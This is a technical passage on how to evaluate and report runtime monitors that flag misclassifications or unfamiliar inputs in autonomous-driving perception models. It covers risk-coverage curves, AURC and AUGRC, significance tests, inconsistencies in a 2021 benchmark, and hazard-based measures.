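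Object detectors need a further check because, according to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), AUROC and FPR95 cannot show when a detector misses an unknown object entirely. If the detector draws no box around the object, the monitor has nothing to score, so neither metric counts the failure.

### Risk and coverage

None of these scores shows what the rest of the vehicle receives. A risk-coverage curve does. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them:

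coverage = (TN + FN) / all images

risk = FN / (TN + FN).

To draw the curve, testers sort the images from the lowest monitor score to the highest and accept them one at a time, computing the risk at each step. In the ten-image set, the classifier gets the two lowest-scoring images right and the third wrong, so the risk is 0 at 20% coverage and 33% at 30%. At a threshold of 0.55, the system accepts four images, one of them misclassified, so the risk is 25% at 40% coverage. At full coverage, the risk is the classifier's error rate, 60%.

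A good monitor's risk-coverage curve stays low and rises only near full coverage. A flat curve means the monitor does no better than rejecting images at random. If the risk rises as the monitor becomes stricter, the monitor is rejecting correct predictions at a higher rate than wrong ones.

If the classifier is wrong on 1% of images, the monitor with 90% recall and 5% false alarms accepts 94,150 of 100,000 predictions, a coverage of 94.2%. Of the accepted predictions, 100 are wrong, so the monitor reduces the risk from 1% to 0.11%. However, the system discards nearly 6% of its predictions, most of them correct.

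### The seven metrics of 2019

In their 2019 framework, Henriksson and colleagues proposed that every study of a monitor include four plots: the ROC curve, the precision-recall curve, the distributions of scores for normal images and outliers, and the risk-coverage curve. They summarized the plots in seven numbers, which they calculated for the two monitors mentioned earlier. One was softmax confidence on a VGG16 classifier, tested with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The other was the variational autoencoder that models the simulated sunny highway and scores a new image by how improbable it is.

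| Metric | Meaning | Softmax | Autoencoder, fog | Autoencoder, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Area under the ROC curve | 0.857 | 1 | 1 |
| AUPRC | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.836 | 1 | 1 |
| TPR05 | Recall at a 5% false-alarm rate | 0.284 | 1 | 1 |
| P95 | Precision at 95% recall | 0.623 | 1 | 1 |
| FNR95 | Share of outliers accepted when the monitor rejects 95% of normal images | 0.0022 | 0 | 0 |
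| CBPL | Coverage at which accuracy returns to its level on normal images alone | 0.2264 | – | – |
| CBFAD | Coverage at which the monitor excludes every outlier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The softmax monitor would be of little use in practice, despite its AUROC of 0.857. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 28% of the outliers. At 95% recall, its precision was 0.623 with equal numbers of normal images and outliers, so it rejected about 57% of the normal images. If only 1% of the images were outliers, its precision at the same recall would be below 2%.

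The two coverage figures are even worse. The classifier was 91.9% accurate on normal images but only about 46% accurate on the full test set, because Henriksson and colleagues counted every prediction on an outlier as an error. To get back to 91.9%, the system had to reject 77% of all images. It could not exclude every outlier at any coverage level, because some of the most confident predictions were wrong. The overlap between the two datasets probably accounts for some of this.

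For the autoencoder, the plots were more useful than the numbers. It separated both kinds of outlier perfectly, but the scores of outliers and normal images lay closer together for city streets than for fog, so the city was the harder case. CBFAD was higher for the city (0.62) than for fog (0.5) only because the city set had a larger share of normal images. Both values are the best possible. A perfect monitor could accept half the images in the fog set, which had about as many outliers as normal images, and 62% in the city set, which had 488 outliers and 788 normal images. Testers should therefore compare CBFAD with the share of normal images in the set. CBPL also depends on the number of outliers, so it needs similar care. The autoencoder has no CBPL because it ran without a classifier.

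### Three segmentation models on four driving datasets

Five years later, in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues applied the risk-coverage curve to models that label every pixel of a street scene. They used three existing models trained on Cityscapes. One was PSPNet, and the other two were versions of DeepLab v3+, built on the large ResNet101 network and the small MobileNet-v2. They tested the models on the Cityscapes validation images and three other datasets: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, A2D2 from south-eastern Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel.

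The monitor used the model's outputs to compute a Mahalanobis distance for each pixel. The researchers fitted it on up to a million correctly labelled training pixels for each of the 19 classes. The monitor rejected a new pixel if the model's output was too far from what was typical of the predicted class.

Henriksson and colleagues measured coverage as the share of labelled pixels that the system accepted, and risk as 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area where prediction and truth agree divided by the area that either covers. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% and a coverage of at least 50%. The table shows the coverage that each model reached at 15% risk.

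| Test set | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 99.19% | 98.18% | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360, training part | 94.59% | 62.22% | 98.31% |
| KITTI-360, validation part | 86.19% | **46.36%** | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | **0.27%** | **0.01%** | **42.66%** |
| BDD100K, United States | **0.08%** | **0.06%** | **0.61%** |
| BDD100K, Israel | **0.16%** | **0.01%** | **0.07%** |

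Figures in bold do not meet the 50% limit. All three models met the requirement on Cityscapes and on the training part of KITTI-360 (which none of them had trained on), and two met it on the validation part. None met it on A2D2 or BDD100K. The larger DeepLab model came close on A2D2, where it would have needed a risk limit of 15.24%. On BDD100K, even the best model would have needed a limit of 28.59%.

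The models themselves did much worse on the unfamiliar data. PSPNet's IoU fell from 82.5% on the Cityscapes validation images to 46.9% on the American ones. The monitor's AUROC also fell, from 0.89 to 0.63, so it became less able to find errors as they became more common. On several test sets, the risk for PSPNet even rose as the threshold became stricter. PSPNet was also the best of the three models on Cityscapes but not on the other datasets, so the Cityscapes results were a poor guide to choosing a model for the others.

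The monitor would probably perform worse in a car than in the table. Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds in each image, spread between the smallest and largest distance in that image, and averaged the results over the dataset. A car could not set a separate threshold for each image in this way, because that requires the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge this and present the figures as the best the monitor could achieve.

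The failures have other causes besides unfamiliar streets. Some BDD100K cameras don't point straight ahead, and A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes. KITTI-360, where the models did best, based its labels on those of Cityscapes. Part of the measured "risk" may therefore come from differences in how the datasets label the same surface.

Pixel coverage is also an odd measure of usefulness. A distant pedestrian takes up a tiny share of an image, so a system could reject every pedestrian pixel and still have a coverage above 99%. Testers should calculate coverage for each class, or at least for the people and vehicles in the scene. Henriksson and colleagues add that rejecting a pixel doesn't remove the danger, and that the vehicle should then proceed with caution.

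### Criticism of areas under risk-coverage curves

To rank monitors, many researchers reduce the risk-coverage curve to the area under it (AURC), which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. For *N* images, sorted from the most trusted to the least, it is

AURC = (1/*N*) Σ_*k* *R_k*,

where *R_k* is the error rate among the first *k* images. It is 0.36 for the ten-image set. This is the average that Jaeger and colleagues used in their benchmark of failure detection.

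Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. A formula in *UtilityBench* (2026) makes it easy to see how much. An error in position *j* adds

(1/*N*) · (1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

to the area. With 1,000 images, an error in first place adds 0.0075 and an error in 500th place adds 0.0007, so the first counts about 11 times as much. But if the vehicle accepts 950 of the 1,000 predictions, it accepts both errors, and neither is worse than the other.

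Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all the images instead of only the accepted ones. They call the result generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. It is the share of all images that end as undetected errors, averaged over all levels of coverage. With AUGRC, the error in first place counts only twice as much as the one in the middle. For a classifier with accuracy *a*,

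AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

A classifier with 95% accuracy and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.9 give an AUGRC of 0.00475 + 0.00125 = 0.006. A better classifier or a better ranking always lowers AUGRC, but it doesn't always lower AURC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC, largely because of four confident errors out of its 446. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can penalise a monitor for mistakes in the dataset.

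The choice of area metric also affects rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

Some papers have not switched to AUGRC. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, kept the excess AURC, which subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have. They reason that AUGRC gives less weight to errors at low coverage, and that nobody reviews these confident errors. In their data the two scores ranked the methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) also keeps AURC but rescales it so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1, in order to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy. Traub and colleagues argue that the rescaled score still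 gives too much weight to confident errors.

Confident errors deserve attention because no practical threshold will catch them. A tester can look at the 20 most trusted errors and correct any wrong labels, so these errors don't need a special weight in an average.

A more basic objection to both AURC and AUGRC is that they weight all levels of coverage equally. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected risk for a target coverage picked at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. No manufacturer would choose coverage this way. A car that discards 80% of its sign readings is useless, however accurate the rest are, yet results at 20% coverage count as much as results at 95%. Traub and colleagues accept that a partial area may suit an application where some levels of coverage are irrelevant, and they recommend the full area for developing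 methods, not for judging a finished system.

A monitor with a higher ranking score can still leave more errors. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored whole regions of street scenes from Cityscapes and ACDC, counting a region as a failure if it didn't overlap any real object of its class. In one comparison, the score with the higher AUROC (0.8420 against 0.8375) left more failures among the 90% of regions it retained (24.71% against 24.46%). The gap is small, and the two measures weight regions differently, because AUROC pooled all regions while the failure rate weighted each image equally. But published monitors are typically this close, and a tester who needs the failure rate at 90% coverage can measure it directly.

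All these scores also ignore how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems with errors in the same positions have the same AURC, even if one reads a speed limit of 30 as 80 and the other confuses two kinds of crossing sign. AUGRC can account for severity if the tester replaces the count of errors with a sum of their severity scores, but somebody then has to decide how serious each confusion is.

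### A minimum set of scores

Testers can cover the main questions with five entries for each monitor. The middle column continues the example of 100,000 images with 1% errors.

| What to publish | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The four counts, for each threat, at a threshold chosen in advance | 900 errors caught, 100 missed, 4,950 false alarms, 94,050 correct predictions accepted | Readers can calculate any other single-threshold score and reweight the threats |
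| Missed-detection rate and false-alarm rate | 10% and 5% | They separate the two kinds of mistake and don't depend on how common errors are |
| Precision and false alarms per minute at the error frequency expected on the road | 15% and about 90 | They show whether a driver could live with the monitor |
| Coverage, and risk with and without the monitor | 94.2%; 0.11% and 1% | They show what the rest of the vehicle receives |
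| AUROC for classifier errors, next to that of softmax confidence | Needs the individual scores | It distinguishes a poor monitor from a good one with a badly chosen threshold |

The counts are the most important entry. If the 2021 benchmark had published them, readers would not have to work out which kind of F1 it used or whether a test set contained any images to accept. The counts also show how many errors a result is based on, which matters for the significance tests in the next section.

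The error frequency on the road is an estimate, and a poor one for a new vehicle. Testers can report precision for a range of error frequencies, such as 0.1% to 1%, and state where the estimate comes from. If they have continuous video, they should count false alarms per minute on it.

Gogulapati gives the risk on the risk-coverage curve at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which is a sensible addition to the single working point. For a car, 95% and 99% would be more relevant than 50%. Gogulapati also handles tied scores by averaging over all possible orders of the tied images. Without such a rule, the curve for monitors that output only yes or no, such as Outside-the-Box, depends on the order of the images in the file.

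F1, MCC, AUPR and the areas under risk-coverage curves are optional. They help readers compare a result with older papers, and F1 and MCC can be calculated from the counts. Testers should not use any of them to choose a monitor for a vehicle, because each combines missed errors and false alarms in a proportion that was not chosen for that vehicle. Testers should also list the missed errors by true and predicted class so that readers can see how many were dangerous, although only scores based on hazards can measure the danger.

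## Comparing monitors across datasets and studies

Researchers seldom test their monitors on the same images, classifier and threshold, so published results are hard to compare. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues is a useful example because it tested three monitors on 79 test sets and published several scores for each. Readers can check these scores against one another and see that some are inconsistent.

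### What the 2021 benchmark found

Ferreira and colleagues attached ALOOC, Outside-the-Box and ODIN to small LeNet classifiers and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. A random monitor, which raises alarms regardless of the image, scores about 0 on the benchmark's main measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

The results for the whole system were also poor. On normal German traffic signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96. Adding a monitor lowered this to between 0.50 and 0.64. The classifier made few errors on these images, so the monitors had little to catch and mostly discarded correct labels. If a discarded label counts as a missing answer, all 43 classes are equally common, and the monitor discards labels at random, the drop in MCC implies that the monitors discarded roughly 38% to 57% of the labels.

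Still, "no more accurate than random" is too sweeping. One result for heavy snow has an MCC of 0.81, which is very good. Even ODIN's MCC of 0.14 on CIFAR-10 images with heavy snow is clearly better than chance, because a random monitor's MCC on 10,000 images would rarely be more than 0.02 from zero. ODIN caught only 19% of the snowy images, though, so it was of little practical use. An average over all 79 sets would hide both cases, so testers should report results for each threat.

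The choice of classifier also limits the conclusion. LeNet is a small network from the 1990s, designed to read handwritten digits. Henriksson and colleagues found in experiments that the same monitor can do well on one network and badly on another, so the 2021 results apply to these monitors on LeNet. Two of the monitors also appear to differ from the published methods of the same name.

Guérin and colleagues retested Outside-the-Box on larger networks, DenseNet and ResNet, where it caught more errors than five other monitors. That alone doesn't prove it beats a random monitor, because a monitor can catch more errors by raising more alarms. Its mean precision was 0.68, but a random monitor's precision equals the share of errors in the test set, so a fair comparison requires that share for each of the 54 scenarios.

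Readers can't rank the monitors by the benchmark's running times, because each monitor ran in a different software library. The library also affects the memory figures. TensorFlow, for example, reserves nearly all of a graphics card's memory by default, regardless of how much the monitor needs.

### Checking the published tables

Readers can work out what share of the test images a monitor should have rejected, even if the paper doesn't state it. If precision is *p*, recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*, rearranging the formula for precision gives the share

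*π* = *pf* / (*pf* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

The share of test images that count as new depends on the test set and the oracle, not on the monitor, so all monitors tested on the same images should give the same value. In the 2021 benchmark, the values differ. With German traffic signs as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the new ones, the share implied by the monitor's scores is 79% for ALOOC and 17% for ODIN.

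Rounding explains small gaps. If a paper reports a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, all rounded to two decimals, the true share of positives could be anywhere from 46% to 57%. But a gap between 17% and 79% is an 18-fold difference in odds, and rounding could cause it only if the false-alarm rate was close to 0 or the precision close to 1.

A random monitor would have a precision of 0.79 on the first mix and 0.17 on the second, so these rows don't show that one monitor is more precise than the other.

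Three more entries need explaining:

| Test set and monitor | Published scores | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with heavy snow, ODIN | Precision 0.29, recall 0.19, MCC 0.14 | Fits a set with 14% snowy images, but the described method gives about 83% |
| Rotated CIFAR-10, ALOOC | Precision 1.0, recall 0.71, false-alarm rate 0, MCC 0 | Impossible if the set contained a normal share of unrotated images |
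| CIFAR-10 with heavy snow, ODIN | "Micro-F1" of 0.80 | A micro-averaged F1 would be at least 0.81 |

The monitor in the first row rejected every image, so its precision of 14% is the share of images that a monitor should reject. Given that share, ODIN's precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of 7.6% and an MCC of 0.14, exactly as published. The scores in this test are therefore consistent with each other but not with the description of the data.

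ALOOC's published MCC of 0 is consistent only with a rotated set containing almost no images that the monitor should accept. If one-sixth of the images had been unrotated, as the method implies, the MCC would have been 0.54.

The third discrepancy is small, but it shows that the micro-F1 column is mislabeled. For a monitor that either raises an alarm or doesn't, micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy. ODIN's accuracy in this test was about 0.82, and rounding in the other scores can't explain the reported 0.80. An F1 average weighted by class size does give 0.80.

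The code for running the monitors is public. Its entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms, under *PRDC_2021_SUT_module*, lists 214 required packages with exact versions, including Keras 2.4.3, TensorFlow 2.4.1 and PyTorch 1.8.1. Exact versions make the experiments easier to repeat, but the list also contains an on-screen keyboard and other parts of the Ubuntu desktop, so it looks like an inventory of one computer rather than of what the benchmark needs. The entry shows no licence, which leaves other researchers without clear permission to reuse the code. Rerunning the code and printing the four counts for each test could settle the inconsistencies.

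### Checking one study against another

Comparing two studies can reveal errors that neither shows by itself. Azeem and colleagues tested the monitors in their tool Monitizer on a network trained on handwritten digits. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for two of these monitors, the energy score and one that uses the classifier's largest raw score.

| Change to the input | Energy | Largest raw score |
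|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| More contrast | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Inverted colours | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Rotation | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Japanese characters | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The two columns add up to 1 in every row. This is suspicious because the largest raw score dominates the energy formula, so the two monitors should rank images almost identically. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the two differed by less than 0.01 on all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test groups. Reversing the direction of one score would turn 0.65 into 0.35 and produce exactly the pattern in the table, but the table doesn't show whether this happened or, if it did, which column is reversed.

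Other inconsistencies in Monitizer's table would remain even if a score were reversed. GradNorm, a monitor that uses the network's gradients, had the best AUROC on noise (0.89) and the worst possible on inverted colours (0). Reversing its score would raise the second result to 1 but lower the first to 0.11. Testing it only on noise would not have revealed the failure on inverted colours.

### The Friedman, Nemenyi and Wilcoxon tests

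When several monitors have been run on the same test sets, a statistical test can show whether their ranking is more consistent than chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues, for example, produced such results by pairing each of four collections of normal images with "near" new classes, which resemble the normal data, and "far" ones, which clearly differ. The table gives the AUROC for four monitors, using the distribution-based oracle.

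| Test group | Energy | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.876 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.809 | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.793 | 0.694 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.619 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.554 |
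| ImageNet-1K, far | 0.895 | 0.852 | 0.895 | 0.743 |
| **Mean rank** | **1.56** | **2.00** | **2.69** | **3.75** |

The Friedman test asks whether the monitors differ at all. It ranks them from 1 (best) to 4 in each row, gives tied monitors the average of their ranks, and compares the mean ranks. With *N* rows, *k* monitors and mean ranks *r_j*, the test statistic is

*χ*² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) · (Σ *r_j*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4).

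If the four monitors were equally good, every mean rank would be close to 2.5, so the statistic would be small and would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. Here it is 4.8 × (27.73 − 25) = 13.1, so at least one monitor differs from the others.

The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two monitors differ significantly if their mean ranks are further apart than

*CD* = *q* · √(*k*(*k* + 1)/(6*N*)).

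The constant *q* comes from a table and adjusts for the number of pairs compared. For four monitors at the 5% level it is 2.569, so *CD* is 1.66. The Mahalanobis distance is significantly worse than the energy score (a gap of 2.19) and softmax (1.75). No other pair differs significantly, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance (1.06).

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares only two monitors but accounts for the size of the differences. ODIN beats the Mahalanobis distance in six rows, by 10 to 21 percentage points, and loses in two, by less than 2 points. The test ranks these eight differences by size. The two losses are the smallest, so they have ranks 1 and 2, which add up to 3. If the monitors were equally good, the probability of a rank sum at least this lopsided would be 10/256, or 3.9%. The difference is therefore significant under the Wilcoxon test, though it was not under the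 Nemenyi test.

Both tests are correct, but they test different things. The Nemenyi test ignores how far apart the scores are and limits the chance of false findings across all six pairs. Running a Wilcoxon test on every pair would require a similar safeguard. The simplest is to divide the 5% limit by the number of pairs, which gives 0.8% here, so the 3.9% result would no longer be significant. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, or 15 pairs, with a limit of 5% for each pair. If none of the monitors really differed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 54%.

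### What "no significant difference" means

The lack of a statistically significant difference between two monitors does not mean they are equally good. ODIN beat the Mahalanobis distance by 19 points on the near classes for ImageNet-1K, but the Nemenyi test on eight rows still found no significant difference between them.

A confidence interval is more informative than a significance test alone. Suppose a test set contains 100 classifier errors, of which monitor A catches 60 and monitor B catches 66. B alone catches 18 errors and A alone catches 12. The difference in recall is 6 points in favour of B, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +17. The difference isn't significant, but B could easily be 10 points better. A developer who wants to replace B with a cheaper monitor such as A should decide beforehand how much recall the system can lose. If the limit is 3 points, the interval has to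 exclude any larger loss, but here it includes losses of up to about 17 points.

A statistically significant difference between monitors is not always important. With enough images, a gap of half a point is statistically significant, even though no driver would notice it.

Retraining the network also changes the results. Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR classifier three times. On the near classes for CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance scored 1.3 points higher than ODIN, but its standard deviation across the three runs was 2.4 points and ODIN's was 1.9, so three new runs could well reverse their order. For softmax, the standard deviation was only 0.3.

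### Why 79 test sets are not 79 independent results

All three tests assume that the rows are independent, but most of the 79 sets from 2021 are altered copies of two datasets, with the same photographs in light fog, heavy fog, snow and so on. If a monitor does badly in light fog, it will probably do badly in heavy fog too, so the second result adds little evidence.

Repeating related results makes differences look more certain than they are. If every row in the table above appeared three times, with no new measurements, *N* would rise from 8 to 24 and *CD* would fall from 1.66 to 0.96. ODIN would then differ significantly from both the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score.

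For three monitors and 79 independent test sets, *CD* would be 0.37. But the 2021 benchmark had only two sources of normal images, German signs and CIFAR-10. With *N* = 2, *CD* is 2.34, so no difference could be significant, because the mean ranks of three monitors can differ by at most 2.

The number of results to count depends on the claim. A manufacturer that wants to know whether a monitor works on one classifier under many kinds of alteration can treat each family of alterations as one result, after averaging over strengths and closely related effects. A researcher who claims that a monitor is better in general needs many classifiers and datasets. Guérin and colleagues had 54 scenarios but only six trained networks. With six results, the smallest *p*-value a two-sided Wilcoxon test can give is 0.031, far larger than the 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ they reported for one comparison.

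Detector results vary much more between test sets than between samples of images from the same set. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* measured how often a detector accepted images of new classes when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images. If the true rate is *p* and the test has *n* images, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is at most 1.95 percentage points for the benchmark's 655 images. Across random subsets of 655 images from the larger test sets, the rate had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points, compared with 12.7 to 16.4 points between the test sets themselves. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more from adding another kind of new class than from adding thousands more images of the same kind.

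### Which results can be pooled

Testers can add up the four counts from two studies if the studies used the same classifier weights, monitor, threshold, oracle and threat, but different images. Studies use different images less often than it seems, because much of this research uses the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Two studies that both used this test set cover only 10,000 distinct images in total.

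Pooling across different threats can reverse a ranking. Suppose one study tests monitor A and another tests monitor B:

| | New classes caught | Errors in fog caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 950 of 1,100 (86%) |
| Monitor B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 645 of 1,100 (59%) |

B is better at both tasks but looks much worse overall, because its study contained mostly fog. Keeping the threats apart avoids this.

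When studies use different classifiers, their monitors' raw scores are not comparable, but the improvements over a common baseline may be. If each study also tested softmax confidence on its own classifier and images, a reader can compare how much each monitor improved on softmax. These improvements still depend on the classifier, so the reader should check how much they vary before averaging them.

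Precision, F1, MCC and the area under the precision-recall curve depend on the share of images to reject, so they should not be averaged across test sets with different mixes. Recording an undefined MCC as 0 would also pull an average down. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on that share, but comparing them requires the same oracle and comparable thresholds. A monitor tuned on the tested threat doesn't belong in the same average as one that had not been exposed to it before the test. Running times are comparable only on the same hardware and software.

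### A one-page reporting form

A form with one column per monitor, threat and strength would have prevented most of the problems in the 2021 tables. The entries below describe an invented test.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-18 trained on German signs; checksum of the weights |
| Monitor | Outside-the-Box, last hidden layer, three boxes per class, own code |
| Benchmark software | Name, version and any changes |
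| Oracle | Alarm required on classifier errors |
| Threat and strength | Fog, level 2 of 3 |
| Test images | 2,000 images of 400 signs, none used for training or tuning |
| Tuning | Ordinary images only; the same threshold for every threat |
| Errors caught and missed | 480 and 120 |
| False alarms and correct predictions accepted | 140 and 1,260 |
| Share of images to reject | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |
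| Recall and false-alarm rate | 80% and 10% |
| Precision and MCC, with formulas | 77% and 0.69 |
| Error rate without and with the monitor | 30%; 8.7% of the 69% it accepts |
| Softmax on the same images | Recall 70% at a false-alarm rate of 10% |
| Recall in three training runs | 76%, 80% and 83% |
| Time and peak memory | 6 ms, 212 MB, with processor and libraries |
| Other monitors tested | Four, results in the appendix |

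Before publishing, the tester should check that the four counts add up to the number of images and that the share of images to reject is the same for every monitor on the same test set. The tester should also recalculate precision and MCC from the counts, and enter "undefined" on the form where a formula divides by zero. If an AUROC is well below 0.5, the tester should check whether the direction of the score is reversed.

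The last row guards against selective reporting. *RankOOD* (2026) introduces a new detector and compares it with 35 others. Its main tables show only the detectors that reached the top five in at least one setting, and a supplement has the rest. This is a reasonable way to save space, but without the supplement, readers would see only the strong monitors and not know how many did worse.

### How current benchmark suites standardise tests

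Most researchers build on the OpenOOD suite. In its first version, some detectors trained on examples of unusual images, and some of the classes in those examples also appeared in the final test, a flaw that the form might have exposed. Zhang and colleagues corrected this in version 1.5, which keeps the training, tuning and testing classes separate. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, the same overlap that made the older results of Henriksson and colleagues less clear.

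For the CIFAR benchmarks, OpenOOD fixes the network (a ResNet-18), the training schedule and the split of the test images (1,000 for tuning and 9,000 for the final test). For the full ImageNet collection, it uses publicly available networks. It covers about 40 methods and calculates the area under the precision-recall curve, AUROC and the error rate at a fixed threshold. Version 1.5 has an automatic search that tunes for the best AUROC on the tuning images, although Azeem and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenOOD, unlike their own Monitizer, doesn't support tuning. Monitizer lets the user choose the objective and creates altered images from the user's own data, which is more useful to a manufacturer with its own classifier.

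Even a standard benchmark suite exists in several versions. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks using a modified copy of OpenOOD, because the copy's version of the GRAM detector follows the original method more closely and uses the network's intermediate layers. Results reported for "GRAM in OpenOOD" in two papers can therefore come from different monitors.

The normal images need checking too. Earlier annotators had been unable to assign 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to any of its 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* examined these images and found that 655 of them clearly showed something outside those classes. In a study that uses the original labels, a perfect monitor would reject these 655 images and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, over a quarter of the 5% that many studies allow.

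### Whether newer monitors do better

Some newer monitors do much better than older ones on images that clearly differ from the training data, but their lead depends on the dataset. ASH, a 2023 method that simplifies the network's internal values before computing a score, had an AUROC of 0.957 on the far classes for ImageNet-1K, compared with 0.852 for softmax. On the near classes, the gap was much smaller (0.782 to 0.760). On the far classes for CIFAR-10, ASH scored only 0.785, while softmax scored 0.907. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best in every case.

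ODIN, the only output-based monitor in the 2021 benchmark, has a similar record. It was worse than softmax on the near classes in all four collections but better on the far classes in three. A wrongly labelled advertising board is more like a near class than a far one, so ODIN would be a doubtful choice for traffic signs.

Newer results suggest that a small correction can make the Mahalanobis distance competitive, although it came last in six of the eight rows above. A 2025 version, Mahalanobis++, scales the classifier's internal values for each image to the same overall length before measuring the distance. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, published in September 2026, Mahalanobis++ and a close variant had the lowest error rates on most of the eight classifiers tested. With the most accurate classifier, Mahalanobis++ was the best of 21 detectors on seven of 15 test sets. Six other detectors were best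 on the remaining eight, so there is still no single detector that is best on every test set.

In the same study, replacing the classifier helped far more than choosing between the leading detectors. On the study's 655 difficult images, the best detector for ResNet50, a network from 2015, still accepted 80.2% of the new-class images when it accepted 95% of normal ones. The best detector for DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters, accepted 64.4%. On each network, the best detector beat the second best by only 2 to 3 points. However, a car's computer may not have room for the larger network.

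The lowest rate came from using vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. A monitor can then check whether the image fits some other name better than any of the known ones. The researchers had a language model list 20 similar things for each known class, giving about 19,600 additional names. Averaged over eight models, this lowered the share of new-class images accepted from 77.8% to 58.6%, and the best combination reached 51.2%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the new classes, the average fell to 13.8%, so the models can evidently tell the images apart, but the generated lists are incomplete. A good list might be easier to write for traffic signs, where the lookalikes are mostly advertising boards, shop signs and foreign signs.

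All these results use the distribution-based oracle. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) instead judged their monitor, SPROUT, against the classifier's errors. SPROUT combines several measures of uncertainty and needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it would suit a classifier that a supplier delivers as a sealed product. They tested it on 35 image and tabular datasets with more than 20 classifiers. It rejected a large share of the errors, and in some cases all of them. To judge such a result, a developer also needs to know the share of correct predictions the monitor rejected.

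Good results in one field may not carry over to another. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every detector that had not trained on labelled failures was within 0.01 of chance. *SABRE* (2026), which proposes a way to choose detectors on a limited budget, points out that researchers often assume a detector will work as well in use as it did in a benchmark. OpenOOD and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* contain general photographs, not road scenes, so a manufacturer has to measure the scores again with its own classifier and camera, although it can adopt their rules for splitting data, tuning and repeating runs.

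## Testing whether alarms prevent accidents

Image-level scores weight all errors equally, regardless of how much harm each one does. If the classifier mistakes a 30 speed-limit sign for a 20, the car drives too slowly, but if it mistakes a stop sign for a 30 speed-limit sign, the car may enter a junction without stopping. A monitor could have high recall while catching nearly all errors of the first kind and hardly any of the second.

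Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take consequences into account. Safety Gain is the hazard the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the useful driving lost because of the monitor.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

To use these measures, the tester first defines two scores for every input *x*. The safety return *S*(*x*) adds up how safe the car is at each later moment of the trip, and the mission return *M*(*x*) adds up the progress it makes. The tester computes them for the system with the monitor, for the system without it, and for a system whose classifier is always right. Over *n* inputs,

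Safety Gain = (1/*n*) Σ (*S*_with − *S*_without)

Residual Hazard = (1/*n*) Σ (*S*_perfect − *S*_with)

Availability Cost = (1/*n*) Σ (*M*_without − *M*_with).

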